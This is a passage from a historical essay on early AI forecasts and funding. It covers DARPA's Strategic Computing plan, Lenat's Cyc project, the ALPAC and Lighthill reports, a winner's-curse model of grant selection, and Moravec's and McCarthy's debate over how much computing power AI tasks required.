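The Japanese announcement alarmed people in Washington, and DARPA published its Strategic Computing plan in October 1983. Its managers proposed to develop faster chips, parallel computers and general AI software, and then combine them in three military systems: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a planning system for the Navy. Large promises helped win the money from Congress, but the plan also set dates for demonstrations.

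In its first demonstration, the Autonomous Land Vehicle only had to follow a road. Later demonstrations would add obstacles, route planning on a map and driving across open country, and a test around 1990 would combine roads and rough ground. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built an eight-wheeled vehicle large enough to carry its own computers and tested it near Denver.

In May 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at 3 kilometres an hour, slower than walking pace. By 1987 it could cover about four kilometres at speeds of up to 20 kilometres an hour. That year a team from Hughes, another aerospace company, had it drive slowly across a few hundred metres of open country using a map and its own sensors. The road-finding program depended heavily on the light, so a setting that worked in the morning could fail in the afternoon, when the shadows had moved. MIT's vision researchers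 had run into the same problem with white cubes on a table. DARPA ended the series of demonstrations in 1988, before the hardest ones had taken place.

The programme also funded university research, some of which lasted longer. Carnegie Mellon used DARPA funds to build its own driverless vans. In 1995 two of its researchers travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered for about 98% of the 2,800 miles, while they operated the brakes and accelerator. This was a considerable achievement, but the route was mostly motorway, and a person had to steer for the remaining 50 miles or so.

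The other two applications had mixed results. The naval project produced an expert system that helped the Pacific Fleet decide which ship could replace another at short notice. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but did not go into regular service. Neither had the broad machine intelligence the plan described, with the ability to see, reason, plan and understand speech.

DARPA had assumed that its chips, parallel computers and AI programs would be ready at about the same time and fit together. The vehicle's builders could not wait for experimental computers or vision programs, so they used what already worked. With extra money, DARPA could pursue all the parts at once, but it could not control the order in which discoveries came.

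### Cyc

The Fifth Generation announcement also led American companies to set up a joint research body, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Texas. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. He had written programs that found interesting mathematical ideas for a while and then ran out of new ones, and he concluded that the programs lacked a broad store of everyday knowledge.

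Bar-Hillel had dismissed the idea of a universal encyclopedia for machines. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to build one by hand. They argued that researchers had long known enough about representing knowledge and drawing conclusions from it, but that "no one has sat down and done it". They called this hypothesis humble and brash.

#### How the plan worked

A person working on Cyc took an article from a one-volume encyclopedia and turned its statements into structured entries. The entry based on an article about coke, the fuel, recorded that it is grey, hard, porous and mostly carbon. The person then added facts the article's author had taken for granted, such as that factories make coke because it is worth more to them than the coal they use. If a fact applied more widely, the person moved it to a more general entry, such as one for all fuels or all industrial processes.

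A program could need many such facts to interpret even two short sentences. In an example McCarthy had suggested, Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. To connect the two events, a program needs the facts that Wellington was still alive, that people react only to events they hear about, and that news of a famous man's death reaches his old enemies.

Lenat and colleagues planned to begin with about 400 very different articles. They expected the rest to be much easier, because a worker could copy a similar article and change the details, for example by starting the article on tigers from the one on lions. They planned for a staff of 10 to 50 people to use this method between 1988 and 1993 to enter the remaining 99% of the encyclopedia, roughly 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long.

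At one paragraph per person per day, a rate they considered conservative, the labour came to about 150 person-years. The sum works with 200 working days a year:

30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 paragraphs per person-year = 150 person-years

This covered only the large staff who would enter most of the encyclopedia. The researchers would write the first 1% of the articles and the first half of the common-sense knowledge, much more slowly.

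The estimate depended on how quickly the number of new common-sense entries needed per article would fall. In autumn 1985 each new article still required dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about 0.1, or one new entry for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need about 3,000 more entries, compared with 720,000 if the rate stayed at 24 per article. The plan treated the rate as something to measure, and said what the team should do if it failed to fall.

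Some of the other tests were easier to postpone. The team planned to connect Cyc to expert systems and see whether those systems improved. If they did not, one possible explanation was that Cyc was still too small and would help only when it approached its final size, so a failed test could be taken as a reason to add more knowledge.

#### What Lenat expected

Lenat's own accounts of his confidence vary. A profile quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* reports an early estimate of twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10% to 20% chance of success. Lenat (1995) likewise recalled that he and Shepherd had started "knowing we had little chance of success". If he gave himself those odds, he thought he would probably fail, so the failure does not by itself show that he was overconfident. But these are later recollections, and in 1985 he and his colleagues admitted that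 they might fail "in some ways" yet still laid out a ten-year schedule that continued into commercial products.

It is also unclear how much labour he expected Cyc to need. Secondary accounts of a 1986 estimate agree that he expected a complete Cyc to need about 250,000 rules, but one gives 350 person-years of work and another gives at least 1,000 and probably twice that. The 150 person-years in the 1985 plan are therefore the safest figure for comparison, provided it is clear that they covered only part of the project.

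#### What Cyc consumed

At the end of 1994 Lenat moved the project into a new company, Cycorp. He had expected Cyc to have enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to collect more by itself through reading and machine learning, but people continued to write most of its rules. Liu (2025), who studied the project's archives, puts the eventual total at about 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million assertions. An obituary reproduced in PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* gives more than 2,000 person-years and over 25 million rules.

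Two thousand person-years is about 13 times the 1985 figure for data entry, almost six times the lower version of the 1986 estimate, and at most twice the higher version. The comparison is rough because Cycorp's staff also spent time on customer work, which was not part of the original goal.

If the higher version is the right one, Lenat estimated the labour fairly well, but it did not produce the result he expected. Cyc ended up with about 120 times as many assertions as the 250,000 rules he had thought necessary. Assertions and rules are not quite the same, and a short fact takes less work than a rule, but a gap this large suggests that his main error was about how much knowledge would be enough. His staff could add entries at a good rate without getting any closer to a system that learned by reading.

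Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was selling it to hospitals and banks. In a search for insider trading, the system inferred from an organisation chart that two people had sat next to each other and so probably knew each other. After thirty years of accumulating general knowledge, Cyc still needed specialists to prepare it for each job. For the hospital version, staff had to add medical information and build a new way for doctors to type their questions.

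Liu concludes that Cyc failed, despite Lenat's "repeated predictions of imminent breakthrough". Gary Marcus was more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*. He did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but thought that researchers still had to solve the problem Lenat had chosen. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the goal of a comprehensive store of knowledge persists. These judgments are compatible, because a project can have a worthwhile aim and a poor estimate of the effort. The later success of language models weakens the case that people had to write down everyday knowledge as rules.

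### What larger budgets changed

Cyc's staff eventually put far more work into its knowledge base than the 1985 plan allowed for, and Japan's institute built machines that reached its minimum target speed. Neither project achieved the abilities that the knowledge or speed was meant to make possible. More money alone therefore did not correct the estimates, but it made the errors easier to see, because nobody could blame them entirely on a lack of funds.

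Speech Understanding Research differed from the other three programmes mainly because its planners set a much narrower goal. They specified the vocabulary, the grammar and the permitted errors, and accepted a system that could not handle ordinary conversation. The other programmes had open-ended goals, such as common sense and broad machine intelligence, with no comparable criteria for deciding when they had been met.

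Setting a numerical target did not ensure success, however. Japan's translation target was also precise, and the project missed it by a wide margin. That target reflected what users wanted, and nobody had a method that was close to reaching it. The project's target for inferences per second involved work engineers already understood, and they met the lower end. The early road tests of the Autonomous Land Vehicle fit the same pattern, since following a clear road was a modest extension of what vision programs could do.

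Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a precise target from the effects of other differences between the programmes. ARPA paid for several competing speech systems, while Lenat's team followed one approach for decades and the Japanese institute committed itself to logic programming. Competition can greatly raise a sponsor's chance of success. If each of four systems has an independent one-in-four chance of meeting a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. With these invented odds, a sponsor with four teams would usually succeed where a sponsor with one would usually fail, even if both had estimated the difficulty equally well.

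The scientists who wrote the speech targets also expected to do the research, so they may have chosen goals they already thought they could reach. DARPA's managers and Japan's ministry were trying to change a whole industry, and their programmes had to satisfy soldiers, companies and politicians as well as researchers. No sponsor gave similar teams the same goal and different budgets, which would have been a fairer test of the effect of funding.

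## What funders' records show

Applicants wrote proposals to win money, and sponsors chose which to fund, so some of the early optimism may have come from the funding system rather than from what researchers believed. Grant letters, budgets and official reviews offer a partial test of whether funding created the optimism or only rewarded researchers who were already optimistic.

### The Rockefeller Foundation's reply

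John McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring a group to Dartmouth for two months. On 30 November 1955 Robert Morison, the Foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered him $7,500 for five weeks. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes Morison's explanation that he and his colleagues found mathematical models of thought "still difficult to grasp very clearly". They would make "a modest gamble" on a new approach but hesitated to risk a substantial sum.

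Morison shortened the workshop but hardly changed its weekly budget. Two months is about 8.7 weeks, so the figures are:

- requested: $13,500 ÷ 8.7 weeks ≈ $1,550 a week
- offered: $7,500 ÷ 5 weeks = $1,500 a week

The Foundation had plenty of experience with computing. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran its natural sciences programme, had published a book on information theory in 1949 with Claude Shannon, one of the workshop's four proposers. That year Weaver also circulated a memorandum that helped start American research on machine translation. He supported the Dartmouth proposal with some restraint and left the decision to Morison. The workshop was the high point of the Foundation's spending on computer science, because the armed services and companies soon paid for most of the field.

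AI's founding workshop cost little partly because a sponsor had doubts. McCarthy and his colleagues had formed their hopes before anyone offered them money, so those hopes can't have come from a generous funder.

### ARPA's terms and the Mansfield Amendment

Large grants came only after ARPA opened its computing office in 1962. By then Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and I.J. Good had guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years to build. ARPA's money came too late to have caused this optimism, though it may have sustained it.

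ARPA paid laboratories to keep working instead of paying for a finished result. The request that McCarthy and colleagues sent from Stanford in June 1969 is a good example. They asked for $1,975,859 (about $18 million today) for the eighteen months from January 1970, divided as follows:

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and staff benefits | $953,272 | 48.2% |
| University overhead | $483,851 | 24.5% |
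| Equipment and computer time | $391,088 | 19.8% |
| Travel, communications, publications and other costs | $147,648 | 7.5% |

The university charged overhead of 57% of salaries to cover its own costs. None of the payments depended on a program reaching a particular standard. The yearly rate of spending was to rise by about 11% in July 1970, and more than half of the increase was $80,000 for extra display consoles. The laboratory had six consoles, which its staff used for about 18 hours a day.

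In their proposal to ARPA, McCarthy and colleagues promised no date for a full solution and named a shortage of well-trained and well-motivated scientists as an important limitation. ARPA kept supporting the laboratory into the 1970s, so it did not fund only those who promised quick success. But the proposal also contained the five-year forecast of a computer-driven car, so the applicants were cautious about intelligence as a whole and much bolder about a single project.

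In November 1969, five months after the Stanford request, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It barred the Defense Department from paying for research that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress loosened the wording the next year, but ARPA's managers kept pressing for practical results.

MIT's proposals changed in the same direction. In 1973 Minsky and Papert wrote that their proposals of 1970 and 1971 had been fairly explicit about research problems but had not given a clear picture of the projects or "their practical consequences". The new proposal arranged the work by area of application and set milestone tests, including the repair of a circuit board and the cup of coffee. They also said there that they would be surprised if any milestone took three years. ARPA's new demands may well have encouraged them to set short deadlines for hard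 problems, but they also wanted clear criteria for their own research, so the timing is at best weak evidence of ARPA's influence.

The amendment's effect on total funding is harder to determine. Some of the histories Muehlhauser consulted date the start of an "AI winter", a period of low funding and low confidence, to around 1973, when DARPA reduced its support. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson instead dated a boom from about 1975 to 1985. He thought the amendment had caused difficulties for basic research, but that the promise of important applications had sustained funding overall. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, remembered it being in "explosive growth". These accounts are compatible if basic research lost money while applied projects gained it. In that case, the new terms gave researchers a reason to promise early applications.

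### The ALPAC report on translation

The agencies that funded machine translation asked for an outside opinion while the research was still going on. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, asked the National Academy of Sciences to appoint a committee, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee in April 1964. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had teased Minsky in 1961 about a bet with no deadline, chaired it. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress.

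Much of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concerns whether the government needed translation machines at all. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. Studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

The translation machines already in use saved little money. At an Air Force centre where staff corrected the computer's output by hand, translation cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words (about $370 today), while outside translators would have cost $33. The average document also took 109 days to pass through the centre, while another government service, which relied on human translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

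Uncorrected machine translations were hard to use. In one test, people who read such translations of Russian physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

The committee also offered an explanation for the earlier optimism. It compared recent machine translations of an article on space biology with sentences from the Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954 and found the older ones more readable. It concluded that early results on simple or selected text had been "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because the 1954 system handled only sentences chosen for it, while the later systems had to translate an unfamiliar article and some were still prototypes. He is right about the systems, but his objection strengthens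 the committee's point about forecasting, because a sponsor who saw the 1954 sentences had learned very little about how a machine would translate an ordinary article.

ALPAC estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years (about $200 million today). Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation itself received closer to $12 million or $13 million. About $1.6 million of the $20 million went to conferences, ALPAC's own costs, a British group and a linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania. He also suspects that much of the Air Force's share paid for computer equipment. On his estimate the sponsors spent less, but they still did not get a satisfactory system.

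The committee wanted research on language to continue. In a July 1966 statement, Pierce asked for four or five centres with $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $3 million a year in total (about $25 million to $30 million today). The committee said the government had been spending an average of $2 million a year. Pierce argued that some of the work had to be done on a large scale because experiments with small models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". He thought researchers could face the real problems only with a big enough grammar, dictionary and collection of texts. He offered knowledge about language in return for the money, but gave no date for a working translator.

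Sponsors paid more attention to the criticism than to the request. Nelson (1967), reporting on the findings in *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". Hutchins judges that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, so the common claim that the government cancelled every project is exaggerated. Other projects, including those at Harvard and the University of Michigan, had closed before the committee reported.

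Researchers had begun to lose confidence before the funding ended. Yngve (1970), who had led MIT's translation project, charted submissions to a journal in the field. He saw a burst of enthusiasm in the late 1950s, then a slow decline as more people found the problems very difficult. Submissions recovered when the subject broadened, and he blamed the report for only part of the final fall. This suggests that funding was not the main source of the early hopes, since they faded while the money was still available.

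### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council paid for most university research on AI. Grant applications were increasing, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer, so the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, sought an independent view from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill, an outsider to AI, spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year, with replies from four British scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

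Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a middle area he called "Building Robots". By a robot he meant an automatic device that imitated certain human abilities without replacing people in any useful work. He also counted as robots programs that worked only in a small artificial setting, such as a chessboard or a table of blocks. He found respectable, if disappointing, progress in automation and brain research. He thought the middle area had failed, and that without it there was no case for treating AI as a single subject.

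His main explanation was combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded when people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow problem, such as working out the structure of a chemical compound, but the methods did not extend to a large body of knowledge. He admired Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU as an exception, but pointed out that on a large computer it could barely hold a slow conversation about a table of blocks.

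Lighthill also reported that respected researchers, whom he did not name, had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. His opinion could affect their grants, so they had a reason to impress him. But they were writing letters, not publicity, and wild predictions risked putting off a sceptical mathematician.

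Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that the middle area was basic research with its own aim, finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that automation and brain research could flourish without it. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy similarly argued that Lighthill had left no place for the field's main task, the study of information and problem solving in general, whether in people or machines. He added that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

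In his defence of AI research, McCarthy called it "only moderately successful" and complained that people often wrote programs to show that a computer could do something new, without explaining how the program worked. He and Sutherland had a good case that Lighthill's categories were unfair to basic research, but a much weaker answer to Lighthill's main finding, that general methods had not worked on large problems.

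Lighthill made no costed recommendations and expected useful work in automation and brain research to continue, but British funders lost confidence in AI as a whole for almost a decade. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser, the government ended its support at all but two universities. The next large national effort followed a September 1982 meeting that led to an AI section in the government's Alvey Programme for computing research.

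### Pressure to promise more

Lighthill suspected that American funding encouraged a show of confidence. He wrote that scientists funded by military agencies commonly "close their ranks" and avoid public disagreement in the hope of a larger total budget. A field that did this would look more confident than its members were. But he gave no examples and had little direct experience of ARPA.

McCarthy blamed the failed predictions on too much faith in general problem-solving schemes. Every so often, he wrote, someone invented one that seemed able to solve any problem once a programmer supplied the facts. Belief in two of them, Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver and MIT's PLANNER, had led to published predictions about what computers would achieve and when. If the schemes had been as good as their inventors thought, the predictions might have come true. McCarthy depended on ARPA himself,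 which gave him a reason not to blame its grants. He also mentioned a third scheme, based on formal logic and the closest of the three to his own approach, but did not link it to any failed predictions.

Both men were explaining the optimism after it had disappointed people. Some of the forecasts are better evidence, because no grant depended on them. Simon announced his four predictions at a banquet, and McCarthy bet £250 of his own money on a chess program. Simon and McCarthy had reputations to protect and a field to promote, but the bet in particular is hard to explain as a way of pleasing a sponsor.

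Grant renewals could also create pressure to promise more. An applicant who has missed one target may make a bigger promise next time, fearing that a smaller one would lose the grant. The proposals to ARPA are mixed evidence of this, since McCarthy and colleagues admitted slow progress in 1969, while Minsky and Papert set short deadlines in 1973.

### How selection can create optimism

A funder can end up with over-optimistic projects even if every applicant is honest. Suppose a project will really cost $1 million and ten teams estimate the cost independently. Each team is equally likely to guess too high or too low, and is typically wrong by a factor of two. In mathematical terms:

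estimate = true cost × 2ᶻ

Here z is a random number from the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and lies between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. Most of the estimates therefore fall between $500,000 and $2 million. If the funder always picks the lowest, it gets the team with the lowest z. For ten teams, the lowest z is −1.54 on average, so a typical winning estimate is:

$1 million × 2⁻¹·⁵⁴ = $1 million ÷ 2.9 ≈ $340,000

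The project then costs about 2.9 times what the winning team said, although nobody exaggerated. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse as more teams compete:

| Number of teams | Typical underestimate by the lowest bidder |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 5.7 times |

The winner's underestimate also grows with the size of the teams' errors. If ten teams are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the winner underestimates by a factor of about 1.9. If they are typically wrong by a factor of three, the winner underestimates by a factor of about 5.4. Early AI researchers had few finished projects to learn from, so their errors were probably large.

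Grant-making fits the lowest-bid model poorly. Morison was answering a single request. ARPA concentrated its AI money on a few laboratories and gave them considerable freedom. Stanford's proposal covered eighteen months of work and did not estimate the cost of the final goal. Sponsors also cared about the quality of the people and their ideas. If cost only moderately influences the choice (a correlation of 0.5 between a low estimate and the sponsor's ranking), the typical underestimate with ten teams falls from a factor of 2.9 to 1.7.

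A closer match is a sponsor with a fixed sum who picks the team that promises the most for it. The calculation is the same, except that the error appears as an inflated promise instead of a low price. Researchers also select themselves, because someone who thinks machine intelligence is twenty years away has more reason to make a career of it than someone who thinks it is two hundred years away. But this selection was incomplete, since Lighthill heard from able people who had joined in despite always having thought robot-building "a precarious or even crazy enterprise".

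Selection of this kind probably made some funded proposals more optimistic, but it can't explain the whole record. If time grew in proportion to cost, a 2.9-fold underestimate would turn a ten-year forecast into 29 years. But chess took 40 years instead of ten, and the drive from Stanford to the freeway took about 41 years instead of five. Simon's chess forecast also wasn't part of a grant competition, so selection among rival bids could not have produced it.

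## How much computing power the tasks needed

Slow computers may explain much of the remaining delay. If a task needs a thousand times more computation than a laboratory can supply, even excellent programmers will miss the predicted date. In 1976 Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford's AI laboratory, thought the available computers were about a million times too slow. John McCarthy, the laboratory's director, disagreed. He thought they might already be fast enough if anyone knew how to program them.

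### Moravec's first estimate

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with a PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories. He estimated how often each could apply a simple operation, such as detecting edges, to an image of a million points:

- The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one such operation. He therefore assumed that it applies a thousand operations to each image.
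- The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
- A PDP-10 running a carefully written program took at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 × 256 points, or about 160 seconds for a million points.

The shortfall in speed was therefore:

10,000 operations a second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

Moravec cut this to about 100,000 because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. That figure covered only vision. For the whole nervous system, he assumed 40 billion nerve cells, each able to switch on or off 1,000 times a second, which gives 40 trillion binary choices a second. By a similar count, a PDP-10 could make at most 27 million, so by this estimate the brain was about 1.5 million times as powerful.

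Moravec estimated that sharing a PDP-10 left each researcher about a tenth of its power, and that convenient programming languages could reduce this to a thousandth.

The second calculation is weaker because it counts changes in nerve cells whether or not they do useful work. Moravec himself later dismissed this way of measuring the brain. The vision estimate compares similar operations, but it depends on his guess that the rest of the visual system works as intensively as the few layers biologists had studied.

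He was still hopeful. He compared AI to early aviation, in which designers with weak engines had to perfect every detail of a wing, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. At that rate, $1 million (about $6 million in today's money) would buy the equivalent of a million small computers by 1986, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10.

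In 1990, $1 million bought very roughly a thousandth of the computing power Moravec had forecast four years earlier. By figures he published later, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS that year, so $1 million bought about 1,000 MIPS. He had noticed that his colleagues were underestimating the computation they needed, but he expected them to be able to afford it sooner than they could.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) also suggested why few people discussed the problem. He wrote that early researchers had worried their machines were too small, but the field had since swept this concern "under the rug", partly because admitting it might cost them funding. He was describing colleagues he knew, but cited no documents to support the claim.

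### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy answered the first essay within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

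McCarthy then used Moravec's numbers to test the claim that brute-force solutions to vision were known. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 computer would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, so if he had such a solution, he should have been able to demonstrate it on one picture. McCarthy called the claim "simply false".

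This is a good argument, because a slow computer only makes a working program take longer, and nobody had a program that could describe an ordinary scene even after nine hours. But the test leaves out the work of finding the program. Nobody gets a vision program right on the first attempt, and trying one version on a thousand pictures at 44 hours each would take five years. Researchers may therefore need a far faster computer to find the right program than to run it.

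McCarthy kept to his view for decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Marvin Minsky took a similar position in the 1990s, saying in Edge's *Smart Machines* that computers had become powerful enough to simulate artificial minds if people could describe those minds clearly enough to program them.

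These claims are hard to test, because a failure can always mean nobody has found the right program yet. Moravec thought the idea was plausible for reasoning but, in *Ripples and Puddles*, called it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data a second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of possible interpretations. Reasoning about a few sentences involves much less data.

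Go later provided some evidence against McCarthy. In 2007 he blamed the weakness of Go programs on poor understanding of how people divide a position into parts and analyse each one. He expected research to correct this sooner or later. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its designers had combined search with neural networks trained on large numbers of games, instead of working out the human method and programming it. This took far more computation than a 1970s laboratory could have supplied. The designers did need new ideas, as McCarthy had predicted, but those ideas worked only on fast machines.

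### From the retina to the brain

Moravec returned to the question twenty-two years later with a simpler calculation. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot-vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million places, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

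100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and assumed that all of it computes equally intensively for its volume:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

In 1976 he had estimated that a million PDP-10s would be needed, each running at just under 1 MIPS, so his new estimate was about a hundred times higher. He now expected cheap computers to reach that higher speed in the 2020s.

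Moravec used Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue's chess power was therefore equal to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check adds very little support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a thousandth would have seemed just as reasonable if the calculation had given that result.

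In the published comments on the paper, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina might not be typical, and suggested comparing numbers of nerve cells instead of volumes. He put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina by this measure and concluded that Moravec's figure might be too low. His ratio implies that it was too high, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives only 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also made an estimate from signals between groups of cells in the outer brain, which came to 10 billion MIPS. Reasonable methods thus gave estimates that differed by a factor of up to 10,000.

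The disagreement affects dates less than it seems to. Moravec thought computing power was doubling every year, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold increase takes about thirteen years. At a doubling every two years, it would take about twenty-seven. Neither figure includes the time needed to write the programs. Forecasts of HLMI made since 2020 have again compared brains with computers, as Moravec did.

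### Thirty years at about 1 MIPS

Moravec's explanation for slow progress depends on his claim that AI programs had about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold. The machines he lists broadly support this claim. Laboratories used PDP-10s, at just under 1 MIPS, for almost all of the 1970s. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAX computers, which provided about 1 MIPS, for $100,000 each (about $300,000 today). By mid-decade they were buying Sun-3 workstations with about the same power for about $10,000 (about $30,000 today).

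The computing power available to each researcher grew more than these speeds suggest. Researchers had to share a PDP-10 but usually had a workstation to themselves. If sharing left each person a tenth of the machine, as Moravec estimated in 1976, the move to workstations gave each researcher about ten times as much power. He also puts the speed of the IBM 704 of the 1950s at "a good fraction of a MIPS", which is high for a machine that could do at most 12,000 additions of real numbers a second. But even a hundredfold increase would have been small compared with the growth in computing elsewhere.

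Faster machines existed, and some AI groups received Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it because the processors spent so long exchanging data. His ordinary desktop workstation provided 20 MIPS. He wrote that AI groups could not afford true supercomputers, but he also blamed McCarthy and others for teaching generations of students that they didn't need such machines.

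If vision programs are any guide, the lack of power was serious. Moravec listed what they could do in real time at different speeds:

| Speed | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex patch of grey shades |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

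The top two speeds were estimated from slower demonstrations. Stanford's cart could follow a white line in 1969, which is consistent with the table. Just following the road on the planned drive to the freeway would have taken about a hundred times more computing power. Moravec's 1979 cart spent ten to fifteen minutes planning each metre. At about 1 MIPS, that is 600 million to 900 million instructions per metre, so a car using the same program at 50 kilometres an hour would have needed a computer of roughly 10,000 MIPS.

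The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced that computing power determined how fast AI as a whole progressed. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess, image analysis and speech, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they thought faster computers were the main requirement. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Success in chess and speech did not show that faster machines would also have helped a project like Cyc, whose staff were entering common-sense facts by hand.

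Hanson also asked whether sponsors should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model of 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that cost the same. If the computers started at 100 MIPS and doubled in power each year, each machine would reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the sponsor kept only ten people and gave each a $10 million supercomputer, they would have that much power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He was conceding that success depended on the number of researchers and their luck as well as on hardware.

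### The shared computer at Stanford

A fast computer is no help until it is usable. The time-sharing system that McCarthy and colleagues had found slow and expensive to obtain had to serve many users while also controlling equipment in real time, and these requirements conflict. An ordinary time-sharing system gives each user a short turn. If twenty people each get a tenth of a second, a program steering a mechanical arm has to wait almost two seconds between turns, by which time the arm may have hit something. The system therefore has to interrupt the other users whenever the arm's program needs to run, without losing their work.

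By June 1969 the Stanford group reported that they had largely solved this problem, except for reliability. Ten graduate students were by then working on vision and related subjects. The delay, which came from underestimating ordinary engineering work, had used up much of the period in which McCarthy, by Moravec's account, had hoped to build a fully intelligent machine.

### Better chess on slower machines

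The most direct way to separate the effect of hardware from that of method is to run a modern program on a slow computer. In August 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, playing at grandmaster standard, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. It ran on a mobile phone and examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. In 2020 Michael Hippke slowed down the program Stockfish 8 and estimated that it could have matched the world champion on a desktop computer from 1994. With better programming, a computer might have matched the champion three years earlier than Deep Blue did, and would not have needed special chips.

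Modern chess software would probably not have made a computer world champion in 1967. At 16,000 instructions per position, Pocket Fritz's search corresponds to about 320 MIPS, while a 1-MIPS laboratory computer of the 1960s could examine only about 60 positions a second. A common rule of thumb is that each halving of speed lowers a chess program's rating by 50 to 100 points. Modern software at 1 MIPS might therefore play at about the level of a strong master, perhaps well enough to have won McCarthy's bet with David Levy.

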